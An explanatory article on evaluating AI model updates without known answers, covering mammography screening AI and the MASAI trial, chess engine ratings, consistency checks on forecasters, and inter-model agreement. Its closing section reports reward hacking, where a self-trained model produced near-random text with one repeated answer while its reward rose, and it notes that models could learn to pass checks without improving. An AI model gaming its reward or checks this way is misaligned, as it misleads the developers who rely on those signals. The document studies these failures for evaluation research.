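The share of interval cancers that a model flags depends heavily on how many women it flags in total. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) measured this at different thresholds on more than a million Norwegian mammograms. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used another model on a smaller Norwegian set.

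| Study | Interval cancers flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hovda and colleagues, top 1% of scores | 8.1% | under 1% |
| Kühl and colleagues | 21.0% | 2.3% |
| Kelly and colleagues | 25.0% | 5.7% |
| Hovda and colleagues, top 10% of scores | 38% | just under 10% |
| Larsen and colleagues, older version | 45.0% | 9.6% |

A model that flagged 10% of women at random would flag about 10% of the interval cancers, so all of these models did much better than chance. The table does not show which one is best, because the countries screen at different intervals and the thresholds differ.

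Kühl and colleagues made a fairer comparison by setting the AI's threshold so that its specificity matched the first radiologist's. Across interval and screen-detected cancers together, the two were then about equal, with the AI flagging 62.6% and the radiologist 63.5%. The AI flagged more of the interval cancers (21.0% against 7.0%), but that comparison favours the AI because interval cancers are by definition the ones that the radiologists' joint decision missed. The first radiologist flagged more of the screen-detected cancers (84.9% against 78.4%), which favour the radiologists for the opposite reason.

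### An update that helped only with cancers already found

Larsen and colleagues compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial AI system, as a developer would after an update. They ran both on the same 117,709 mammograms from 2009 to 2018. Transpara scores each mammogram from 1 to 10, and both versions gave the top score to about a tenth of them.

| Mammograms given the top score | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
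|---|---|---|
| 737 screen-detected cancers | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
| 200 interval cancers | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| 3,071 false alarms by the radiologists | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) |

The update clearly improved results on the cancers that radiologists had found but made no difference on the interval cancers. The new version also gave the top score to more of the women whom the radiologists had recalled unnecessarily. Part of its gain may therefore come from closer agreement with radiologists, including on their mistakes.

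Larsen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that many interval cancers leave no visible sign on the earlier mammogram, so no version could flag many more of them. That is plausible, but the two versions did not flag all the same cancers. The update gave the top score to 23 interval cancers that the old version had scored lower, and lowered the score of 24 others, so 113 of the 200 got the top score from at least one version. Unless many of those flags were due to chance, a better version could flag more interval cancers than either of these did.

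An overall score would have hidden this. Larsen and colleagues also report the probability that a mammogram with cancer scores higher than one without. For both kinds of cancer together, it rose from 0.908 to 0.928, but nearly all of the rise came from screen-detected cancers, which outnumber interval cancers by almost four to one.

### What a later diagnosis cannot settle

A diagnosis after an AI alarm does not prove that the AI detected the tumour. The tumour may have developed after the mammogram, or the AI may have reacted to something else in the image. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers. In 19 cases they could see no sign of the cancer. The AI had marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11.

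The AI appears less successful when only correctly placed marks are counted. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier Swedish study of 429 interval cancers, in which the AI gave 143 the top score. Only 83 of those, or 19% of all 429, had visible signs on the earlier mammogram and a mark in the right place.

Some cancers also stay hidden because doctors rarely biopsy women whose images look normal. If researchers calculate accuracy only from women who had a biopsy, the result has verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* (2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal images, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal images, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those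 have cancer. Among the patients who had a biopsy, sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and specificity is 35/60, or 58%.

If instead the patients who had a biopsy were typical of all those with the same imaging result, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal images and 50 of the 400 with normal ones would have cancer. The sensitivity would be 57% and the specificity 91%. But this correction relies on only five cancers that biopsies found in patients with normal images. If they had found two, the estimated sensitivity would be 77%.

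Follow-up reduces verification bias because many hidden tumours eventually cause symptoms or show up at a later screening, but slow-growing ones may not do so before the study ends. Some researchers therefore immediately check the mammograms that the AI flags. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which mammograms with high AI scores went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged them. This can reveal cancers that both readers missed, but the radiologists at the meeting may also fail to see a tumour and dismiss the mammogram.

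The bias may start to favour the AI once clinics use it to decide whom to recall. Biopsies then quickly confirm many of the cancers it flags, while the cancers it misses may stay unknown for years.

Overdiagnosis is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. A biopsy correctly identifies them as cancer, so finding them counts as a correct result for the AI, but a woman may have unnecessary treatment. Follow-up cannot show what would have happened without treatment.

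### The MASAI trial

A randomised trial can deal with several of these problems by comparing what happens to two similar groups of women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, Transpara 1.7 scored each mammogram and helped radiologists look for suspicious areas. Two radiologists read each mammogram with the top score, and one radiologist read each of the others.

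According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. It also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The main result came in January 2026, when *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with standard screening, or about 82 and 93 women. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse than standard screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate, and the upper limit of 1.18 met that test.

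Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. That is the best single estimate, but the data are also compatible with no reduction or an increase of up to 18%.

Sensitivity gave a clearer result. It was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. Specificity was 98.5% in both. But overdiagnosis can also raise sensitivity. If all the extra cancers in the AI group were harmless and the rate of interval cancers stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still rise to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%.

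The AI group had 1.4 more screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.21 fewer interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a 95% interval for the difference in interval cancers, from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Even if the true reduction were 0.70, about half of the extra screen-detected cancers would not have appeared as interval cancers within two years. A later screening might have found them, or they might never have caused harm.

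The expert panel considers overdiagnosis the less likely explanation, because most of the extra cancers were invasive, small, and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That supports a real benefit, but doctors cannot tell from the type of tumour whether it would have harmed a particular woman. Later screenings would provide better evidence. If the AI only brought diagnoses forward, doctors should eventually find fewer new cancers in the AI group, and the totals in the two groups should converge. If the AI group's total stayed higher, that would suggest overdiagnosis.

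Even with these uncertainties, the MASAI trial measures how screening turns out when radiologists use the AI. Studies of old mammograms cannot measure this, because nobody acted on the AI's alarms. Radiologists in the trial could follow the AI's advice, ignore it or rely on it too much, and all of this affected the outcomes. The researchers also did not have to decide whether each later tumour was already visible at screening. Random assignment makes tumours that no radiologist or AI could detect about equally common in both groups, so they do not favour either one.

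However, MASAI tested a whole screening process, including the radiologists and the rules for how many of them read each image. So a better result in the AI group would not by itself show that the AI model was more capable than a radiologist or another model.

### Judging an update before the outcomes arrive

MASAI's result on interval cancers came almost five years after the first woman entered the trial. By then, Transpara 2.1 had been available to clinics for more than a year. The trial provided no direct evidence on whether that update had helped.

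A new trial would also need to be very large, because interval cancers are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, researchers would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as in MASAI.

A developer can avoid the wait by running both versions on old mammograms with known outcomes, as Larsen and colleagues did, but those images may no longer resemble current ones. Kelly and colleagues chose their model's threshold using images from around 2016, then ran it alongside radiologists at 12 sites across two screening services from late 2023. The model flagged 11.3% of women in one service and 12.3% in the other, while the first radiologists to read the images flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Newer mammography machines were one probable cause.

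Kelly and colleagues had no long-term outcomes, so they used the recall rate as a substitute. They aimed to keep the model's rate within two percentage points of the first radiologist's, and made the threshold stricter after about two weeks. This was a sensible way to limit unnecessary recalls, and there was good reason to think the images had changed. But the rule would also lead to a stricter threshold for a model that flagged more women because it had become better at detecting cancer.

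## Chess engines stronger than any human

Chess engines, the programs that analyse positions and choose moves, have long played better than any human. Their developers can still find out whether an update helped by having the new version play the old one. The rules determine who won, so nobody has to know whether each move was the best one. A game also ends within hours, whereas doctors may need years to find out whether an AI model was right about a mammogram.

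### From game results to ratings

A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, uses these results to give each player a rating. For two players A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, it predicts:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Players with equal ratings are each expected to score 50%, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score 91%. These expected scores come from the Rasch formula applied to contests, with one unit of ability equal to about 174 rating points. After each game, the system moves both ratings in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores.

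Suppose the new version of an engine plays 1,000 games against the old one. It wins 180, draws 700 and loses 120, so it scores 530 points, or 53%. The rating difference that predicts this score is:

difference = 400 × log₁₀(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 21 points

The standard error of the score comes from the spread of the individual results:

SE = √[ ((180 × 1² + 700 × 0.5²)/1,000 − 0.53²) / 1,000 ] ≈ 0.0086

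The 95% interval for the score is 51.3% to 54.7%, or a gain of 9 to 33 rating points. The update very probably made the engine stronger against its old version. The same proportions over only 100 games would give an interval from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 58, so the developer could not rule out damage.

### What a rating leaves out

A rating describes a player's strength relative to the others in the pool. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) points out that Elo ratings are valid only for the players they cover. If every engine in a pool improved equally, their ratings would not change. Measuring how far engines are ahead of people requires games between the two groups.

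The formula also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule, and games between engines can too. Suppose version 2 scores 70% against version 1, version 3 scores 70% against version 2, and version 1 scores 70% against version 3. A developer who tests each version only against the one before will record two gains of 147 points. Those gains imply that version 3 will score 84% against version 1, but it scores 30%.

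If all three versions play each other equally often, they get the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts 50% for every match. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that Elo has a unique fixed point even when its assumptions fail, so stable ratings are not evidence that the players have a single order of strength. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites violations of transitivity among Go programs and in human chess games. It also warns that near-copies of one player can distort the ratings. For example, adding many copies of version 1 would raise version 2's rating, because version 2 beats them, and lower version 3's, because version 3 loses to them. The developer can reduce these risks by testing each new version against several older ones and against engines of a different design.

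Most tasks have no opponent and no rules that decide a winner. Two models can disagree about the cause of a disease, for example, but no rule determines which one is right. Even in chess, the result of a game does not show which moves were mistakes.

### Mistakes that an amateur can recognise

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for individual mistakes in superhuman chess engines without knowing the right answers. A consistency check tests whether a model's answers to related questions can all be true together. The general rule is:

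P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

Here the x's are questions and the y's are their true answers. If the questions satisfy relation P, their true answers must satisfy relation Q. If a model's answers to such questions do not satisfy Q, at least one is wrong, but the check does not identify which.

For example, a team must survive the group stage to win the football World Cup. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the cup should therefore give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If its forecast for the group stage is 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, whatever happens at the tournament.

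Fluri and colleagues tested chess evaluations for consistency in four ways. If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it (forced moves). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation (board symmetries). Giving White's position to Black and Black's to White should only swap the players' chances (mirrored positions). An engine's evaluation should stay about the same after it plays the move it considers best (recommended moves), although small changes are normal because the game is closer to its end.

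They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). For each evaluation, Leela searched 400 nodes (positions that might arise later in the game), which is enough for superhuman play. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
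|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetries | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black played it, Leela's estimate fell to zero because the move let White force checkmate.

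Most of the positions came from the middle of master-level games, but the symmetry check used computer-generated positions without pawns, which are rare in such games. It also recorded the largest difference among several versions of each board, which gave it more chances to find a failure. Its higher failure rate therefore does not mean that Leela handles rotations worse than recommended moves.

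### When consistency follows strength

An engine usually plays better when it searches more positions, so extra search can stand in for an increase in capability when testing the method. Fluri and colleagues varied Leela's search from 1 to 3,200 nodes and repeated the recommended-move check. The share of differences above 0.1 fell at every step, from 32.9% to 0.5%. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. A developer could have put the settings in the right order from the consistency results alone.

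The method was less reliable for engines with different designs. Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of Stockfish, another superhuman engine. One evaluates positions with a neural network and the other with rules written by chess experts. They adjusted how far each version searched until it scored about 50% against Leela in a match of at least 1,000 games, which made the two versions about equally strong. The neural-network version had differences above 0.1 in 15.3% of mirrored positions, compared with 7.9% for the other. It also failed about twice as often on recommended moves and board symmetries, but slightly less often on forced moves.

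The match against Leela gave no sign of damage, but a developer who replaced the handwritten rules with the network and adjusted the search to suit it could have taken the extra failures for damage. An engine can misjudge a position and still choose the right move, for example if it overrates all the moves by the same amount.

Random positions may also miss the worst failures. Fluri and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random boards, keeps those on which Leela is most inconsistent, and combines and alters them to make new ones. With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, differences above 0.5 occurred on 0.05% of random boards and on 0.2% to 0.5% of the boards from three runs of the algorithm. Fluri and colleagues report up to nine times as many failures as with random search. Small differences became less common because the algorithm selected for large ones.

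This kind of search, called adversarial search, can mislead a developer comparing two versions. Boards chosen because the old version fails on them will make the new version look more consistent, even if it has just as many weaknesses elsewhere. The developer needs to search for failures in both versions with the same effort, or use boards chosen without reference to either.

### Forecasts of events that have not happened yet

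Consistency checks can also test forecasts long before anyone knows the outcome. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models from 2023, about events up to 2050. The researchers rated each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the rating exceeded 0.2.

| Check | What the answers should satisfy | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
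| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | The 100-metre record never gets slower over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was more consistent on every check, though only slightly on Bayes' rule. In a separate test that repeated identical questions, random variation explained less than a fifth of the strong violations. These results show that both models made many errors, but not that GPT-4's forecasts were more accurate.

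*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, using questions whose outcomes were known but came after the models' training data ended. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always says 50% scores 0.25.

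The study tested eight language models, some with more than one prompt, on ten checks. The table shows the correlation between the models' inconsistency and their Brier scores, on questions from forecasting websites and on questions generated from news articles. A high correlation means the less consistent models were also less accurate. The last column shows whether a model that assigns 50% to every question would pass.

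| Check | Websites | News | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | fails |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | fails |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B without A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | fails |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | passes |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | passes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | passes |
| If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | passes |
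| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | passes |
| P(A) equals its average over B happening or not | 0.20 | −0.11 | passes |
| P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | passes |
| **All ten together** | **0.62** | **0.49** | |

A model that answers 50% to every question gives no information about the future, yet it passes seven of the ten checks. On the news questions, the three checks it fails had the strongest correlations with accuracy. The negation check is the easiest to run, but better results on it went with lower accuracy on those questions, so a developer who used it alone could have preferred the worse forecaster.

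The combined result is more encouraging because, on both sets of questions, it followed accuracy more closely than the models' error rates on MMLU did. Error rates on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. But Paleka and colleagues tested few models and left out any with a Brier score worse than 0.25, which requires knowing the outcomes. They also acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. They published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028, for which nobody can calculate a Brier score yet.

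### Newer models

The link between consistency and accuracy also appears in models from 2026. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models to forecast an unnamed stock's return for the next day. They measured a model's inconsistency by the profit from a Dutch book, a set of bets at the model's own odds that is certain to make money. In one case, a model gave a small fall a 40.00% chance, a small rise 38.33%, and either of the two 81.67%. If each bet paid $1, a gambler could buy the first two for 78.33 cents, sell the third for 81.67 cents, and keep the difference whatever happened.

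*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes testing AI models using a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. The theorem states that a set of bets guaranteed to profit from a forecaster, called a Dutch book, is impossible exactly when the forecasts fit some probability distribution. That distribution may be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150%, and against whom nobody could construct a Dutch book.

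The ranking of the 15 models by consistency correlated at 0.91 with their ranking by Brier score. This is strong evidence that consistency and accuracy tend to go together in current models. However, the accuracy ranking is uncertain because only 32 of the 105 pairs of models had clearly different Brier scores, and some models may have seen the actual stock prices in training.

Changing the prompt can affect consistency as much as changing the model might. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, all 14 questions about a stock in a single prompt, its inconsistency almost disappeared. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made the model more inconsistent. The model was the same throughout, so using identical prompts to compare models matters here too.

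Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, looked at single answers as well as whole models. Suppose a model reads reports from a source and estimates a 60% chance that the source is careful. It also estimates that a claim has a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 40% if it is not. Together these imply:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

If the model outputs 50% when prompted about the claim directly, the errors in the two figures must add up to at least 20 percentage points, whatever the true probability is. The check therefore sets a minimum for the combined error but no maximum.

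Potash tested seven recent models on problems with exactly calculable answers. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The gaps were less useful for comparing models. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26 on a log-odds scale, but Gemini's average error was 0.73 and GLM's was 0.41. If a developer had replaced GLM with Gemini, the average gap would have stayed the same while the average error grew by more than three-quarters.

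### Improving consistency without improving accuracy

The correlations come mostly from comparing different models. A developer judging an update needs to know whether the two measures also move together when one model changes, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

Fluri and colleagues found that improving one kind of consistency in GPT-4 did not make the model more consistent in general. When they told it to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together, strong violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the paraphrase check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

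Paleka and colleagues later built a system that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted its forecasts to remove the contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the system used, but did not reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their accuracy.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) explains how removing a contradiction can make a forecast less accurate. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event implies the first, so the forecasts cannot both be right. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the change makes it wrong.

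Yuan and colleagues then tried several corrections on forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the web for news.

| Correction | Contradictions removed | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | 100% | +4.0% |
| Smallest numerical changes that make them consistent | 100% | −2.8% |
| Separate model trained for accuracy and consistency | 83% to 86% | −9.3% |
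| The same model trained without the consistency goal | 37% to 52% | −9.7% |

The first two corrections removed every contradiction the researchers measured, so both would have had perfect results on a consistency check, but one made the forecasts worse and the other made them slightly better. In the last two rows, dropping the consistency goal left many more contradictions but did not significantly change accuracy. The trained model's advantage depended much more on reading the reasoning behind the forecasts, and without that reasoning the improvement in the Brier score fell to 2.7%.

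Leela's results were different because extra search was meant to improve its play, and nobody had adjusted the engine to pass the consistency checks. Consistency is better evidence of improvement when the developer has not trained or prompted the model to be consistent. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on such checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better.

### How many answers could still be wrong

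A consistency check establishes little by itself. Suppose a developer has 50 pairs of yes-or-no questions that nobody can answer, each pair made up of a question and its opposite. The old version of a model contradicts itself on 12 pairs and the new version on 5.

Each contradictory pair contains exactly one right answer, while each consistent pair contains either two or none. The old version therefore has between 12 and 88 right answers, and the new one has between 5 and 95. Although the new version is more consistent, it could have more right answers than the old one or fewer.

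To estimate which is more likely, let q be the share of consistent pairs that are right. Then:

old version: 12 + 2 × 38 × q right answers

new version: 5 + 2 × 45 × q right answers

If q is 0.8 for both versions, the old one gets about 73 answers right and the new one gets 77. The new version is ahead whenever q is above 0.5 and unchanged by the update. But if the update made the model hold mistaken views more consistently, and q fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the new version would get only 59 right. The check would show an improvement even though the model had lost about 14 correct answers.

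Consistency checks are therefore most useful for damage that can affect one question without affecting related ones, such as the server faults that corrupted some of Claude's replies in 2025. If a fault spoils the answer to a question but not to its opposite, the two answers will often contradict each other, and engineers could detect an increase in contradictions without an answer key. A check may also detect a model that has become more sensitive to wording, or that handles a question well on its own but not as part of a larger one.

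The checks cannot detect damage that leaves all the related answers consistent with each other. If a model learns a false theory from its training data, it may apply the theory to every question and pass every check. A model that loses its information about an election and gives each of two candidates a 50% chance can pass too. Some damage passes one check but fails another. If an update replaced every probability with its opposite, so that 90% became 10%, the probabilities of an event and its negation would still add up to 100%. But the model would give a candidate a lower chance of winning by at least 1% than of winning by at least 5%, which is impossible.

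An improvement can also look like damage. Suppose the old version assigns 50% to every event and its opposite, while the new one assigns 80% to events that happen and 30% to their opposites. The new version fails the negation check every time because each pair of forecasts adds up to 110%, but the Brier score on these questions improves from 0.25 to 0.065.

The developer can estimate q for each version with a surrogate test, but it may be different on the questions that nobody can answer.

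## Using agreement between answers as a substitute for truth

Consistency checks compare the answers a model gives to related questions. A developer can also put the same question to several models, or to one model several times, and count how often the answers match. These counts are enough to estimate each model's accuracy without an answer key if the models make their mistakes independently, but if they make the same mistakes, the calculation can make a mediocre model look perfect.

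### Three models and no answer key

Suppose that three models answer a large number of yes-or-no questions. Count each "yes" as +1 and each "no" as −1, then multiply two models' answers to the same question. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their errors are independent, the average product is:

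c₁₂ = [a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)] − [a₁(1 − a₂) + (1 − a₁)a₂] = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The developer can measure c₁₂ directly, because it is twice the agreement rate minus one. Three models give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ removes everything except the first model's accuracy:

(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

For example, models 1 and 2 might agree on 74% of the questions, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. Then c₁₂ = 0.48, c₁₃ = 0.32 and c₂₃ = 0.24, so (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.64. The accuracies of models 1, 2 and 3 are therefore either 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, or 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

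If every model reversed every answer, the same pairs would still agree, so agreement cannot show whether most of the models do better or worse than chance. The developer has to assume they do better. That is usually safe, but less so on questions where the obvious answer is wrong, which may include some that nobody can answer.

The idea of estimating accuracy from agreement is much older than language models. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) used doctors' assessments of the same patients to estimate how often the doctors made mistakes, without knowing the patients' true condition. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) used agreement rates to estimate the accuracy of machine learning programs.

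A tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the question breaks the assumption that errors are independent. Three models that call every number prime, as GPT-4 nearly did in March 2023, always agree, so the formula puts their accuracy at 100% even when half the numbers are composite. The developer can detect this bias without knowing the answers by tossing a coin to decide whether to ask each question or its opposite. About half the correct answers will then be "yes", so an unbiased model should say "yes" about half the time.

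If the answers are numbers, two models that are both wrong will seldom give the same wrong number by chance. Suppose they never do, so two models agree only when both are right. If three models with accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃ also err independently, their pairwise agreement rates are a₁a₂, a₁a₃ and a₂a₃. Rates of 72%, 63% and 56% then give a₁² = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the first model's accuracy is 90%. This is the only solution, because an accuracy cannot be negative.

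### Judging an update with a third model

A developer who only wants to know whether an update helped needs just one other model. Take the 30 changed answers again, and suppose that all the questions were yes-or-no questions. Every changed answer is then either a gain or a loss. The developer puts the 30 questions to a third model and counts how often it sides with the new version (N) and with the old one (O). If the third model's accuracy on these questions is a₃, and its errors are independent of both versions' errors, the expected result is:

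N − O = (G − L)(2a₃ − 1)

With 20 gains, 10 losses and a third model that is right 70% of the time, the third model is expected to agree with the new version 17 times and the old version 13 times. Dividing the difference of 4 by 0.4 gives the true net gain of 10. To get the direction right, the developer only needs to know that the third model's accuracy, a₃, is above 50%. It may not be, because models tend to change their answers on questions they find hard, and the third model may find them hard too.

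Chance alone could easily produce a count of 17 to 13. But if the developer had 10,000 questions and 3,000 changed answers, and the count was 1,700 to 1,300, the estimated net gain would be about 1,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 750 to 1,250.

The method fails if the update made the new version copy the third model. This is a realistic danger because developers often train one model on another's answers. Suppose all 30 changed answers now match the third model's, but only 12 are correct. The count favours the new version 30 to 0, even though the update gained 12 correct answers and lost 18.

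### When models make the same mistakes

Three copies of a model that is 60% accurate always give the same answers, so all three values of c are 1 and the formula estimates their accuracy at 100%. Partial copying also inflates the estimate, but by less. The table shows the estimates for three models that are each 60% accurate, give identical answers to some questions, and make independent errors on the rest.

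| Questions they answer identically | Agreement between any two | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 60% | 60% |
| A quarter | 64% | 76% | 60% |
| Half | 76% | 86% | 60% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 60% |

A developer who trained all three models on the same new data could move them from the first row to the third without improving any of them.

With a fourth model, the developer can partly test for independence. If all the errors are independent, then c₁₂ × c₃₄, c₁₃ × c₂₄ and c₁₄ × c₂₃ should be equal, apart from random variation. A clear difference between them means that some pair of models shares mistakes. However, four models that share their mistakes equally would also pass the test, as would four copies of one model, for which every c is 1.

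Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

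Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone produces, since two models that are each right on 95% of yes-or-no questions will agree on about 90% of them even if their errors are independent. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. If mistakes have continued to become more similar as models improve, agreement exaggerates the accuracy of today's leading models more than it did for weaker ones.

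Some newer methods try to work out which models deserve more trust. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, had several language models compare pairs of texts, such as two summaries of one article. They extended the formula behind chess ratings by giving each judge k its own value σ:

P(judge k prefers text i to text j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(quality of i − quality of j) / σₖ))

The larger a judge's σ, the noisier its preferences and the less closely they follow differences in quality. The method estimates the texts' quality and every judge's σ together, without human ratings. It ranked texts better than a simple average of the judges' preferences. Contradictions such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A were also less frequent among judges with a small σ.

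This method handles erratic judges, but not a bias that the judges share. If all of them preferred longer texts, their preferences would be consistent and would agree with each other. The method would then rank the texts partly by length, and the judge that followed length most closely could get the smallest σ.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Developers can also use agreement to train a model on problems without an answer key. The model attempts each problem many times, and the attempts that match its most common answer earn a reward. If 40% of its attempts at a problem are right and the rest are scattered over many wrong numbers, the most common answer is almost always the right one, and training can raise the share of right attempts towards 100%. But if 45% of the attempts give the same wrong number, training on that problem alone will reduce the share of right attempts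 towards zero.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At each step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. An answer earned 1 if it matched the majority answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained the model separately on three collections of problems and measured its accuracy on three mathematics competitions kept out of training.

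At its peak, the model's average accuracy on the competitions was about twice its level before training, whichever collection the researchers used. On two of the collections, training on the majority answer worked about as well as training on the correct answers. Random rewards can also improve this model, so part of the gain may not depend on the majority answers being right.

The third collection, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did in training on correct answers, and peaked after 400 to 600 steps at roughly three-quarters of the level that training on correct answers eventually reached. Then accuracy collapsed while the reward suddenly jumped, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the model had improved sharply. The reward jumped because the model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer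 to nearly every problem, which was an easier way to produce answers that agreed.

The same collapse happened on one of the easier collections when Shafayat and colleagues trained on it for more than two passes. They point out that the collapse follows from the reward itself, since a model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself and earns the maximum reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) mentions the simplest case, a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem.

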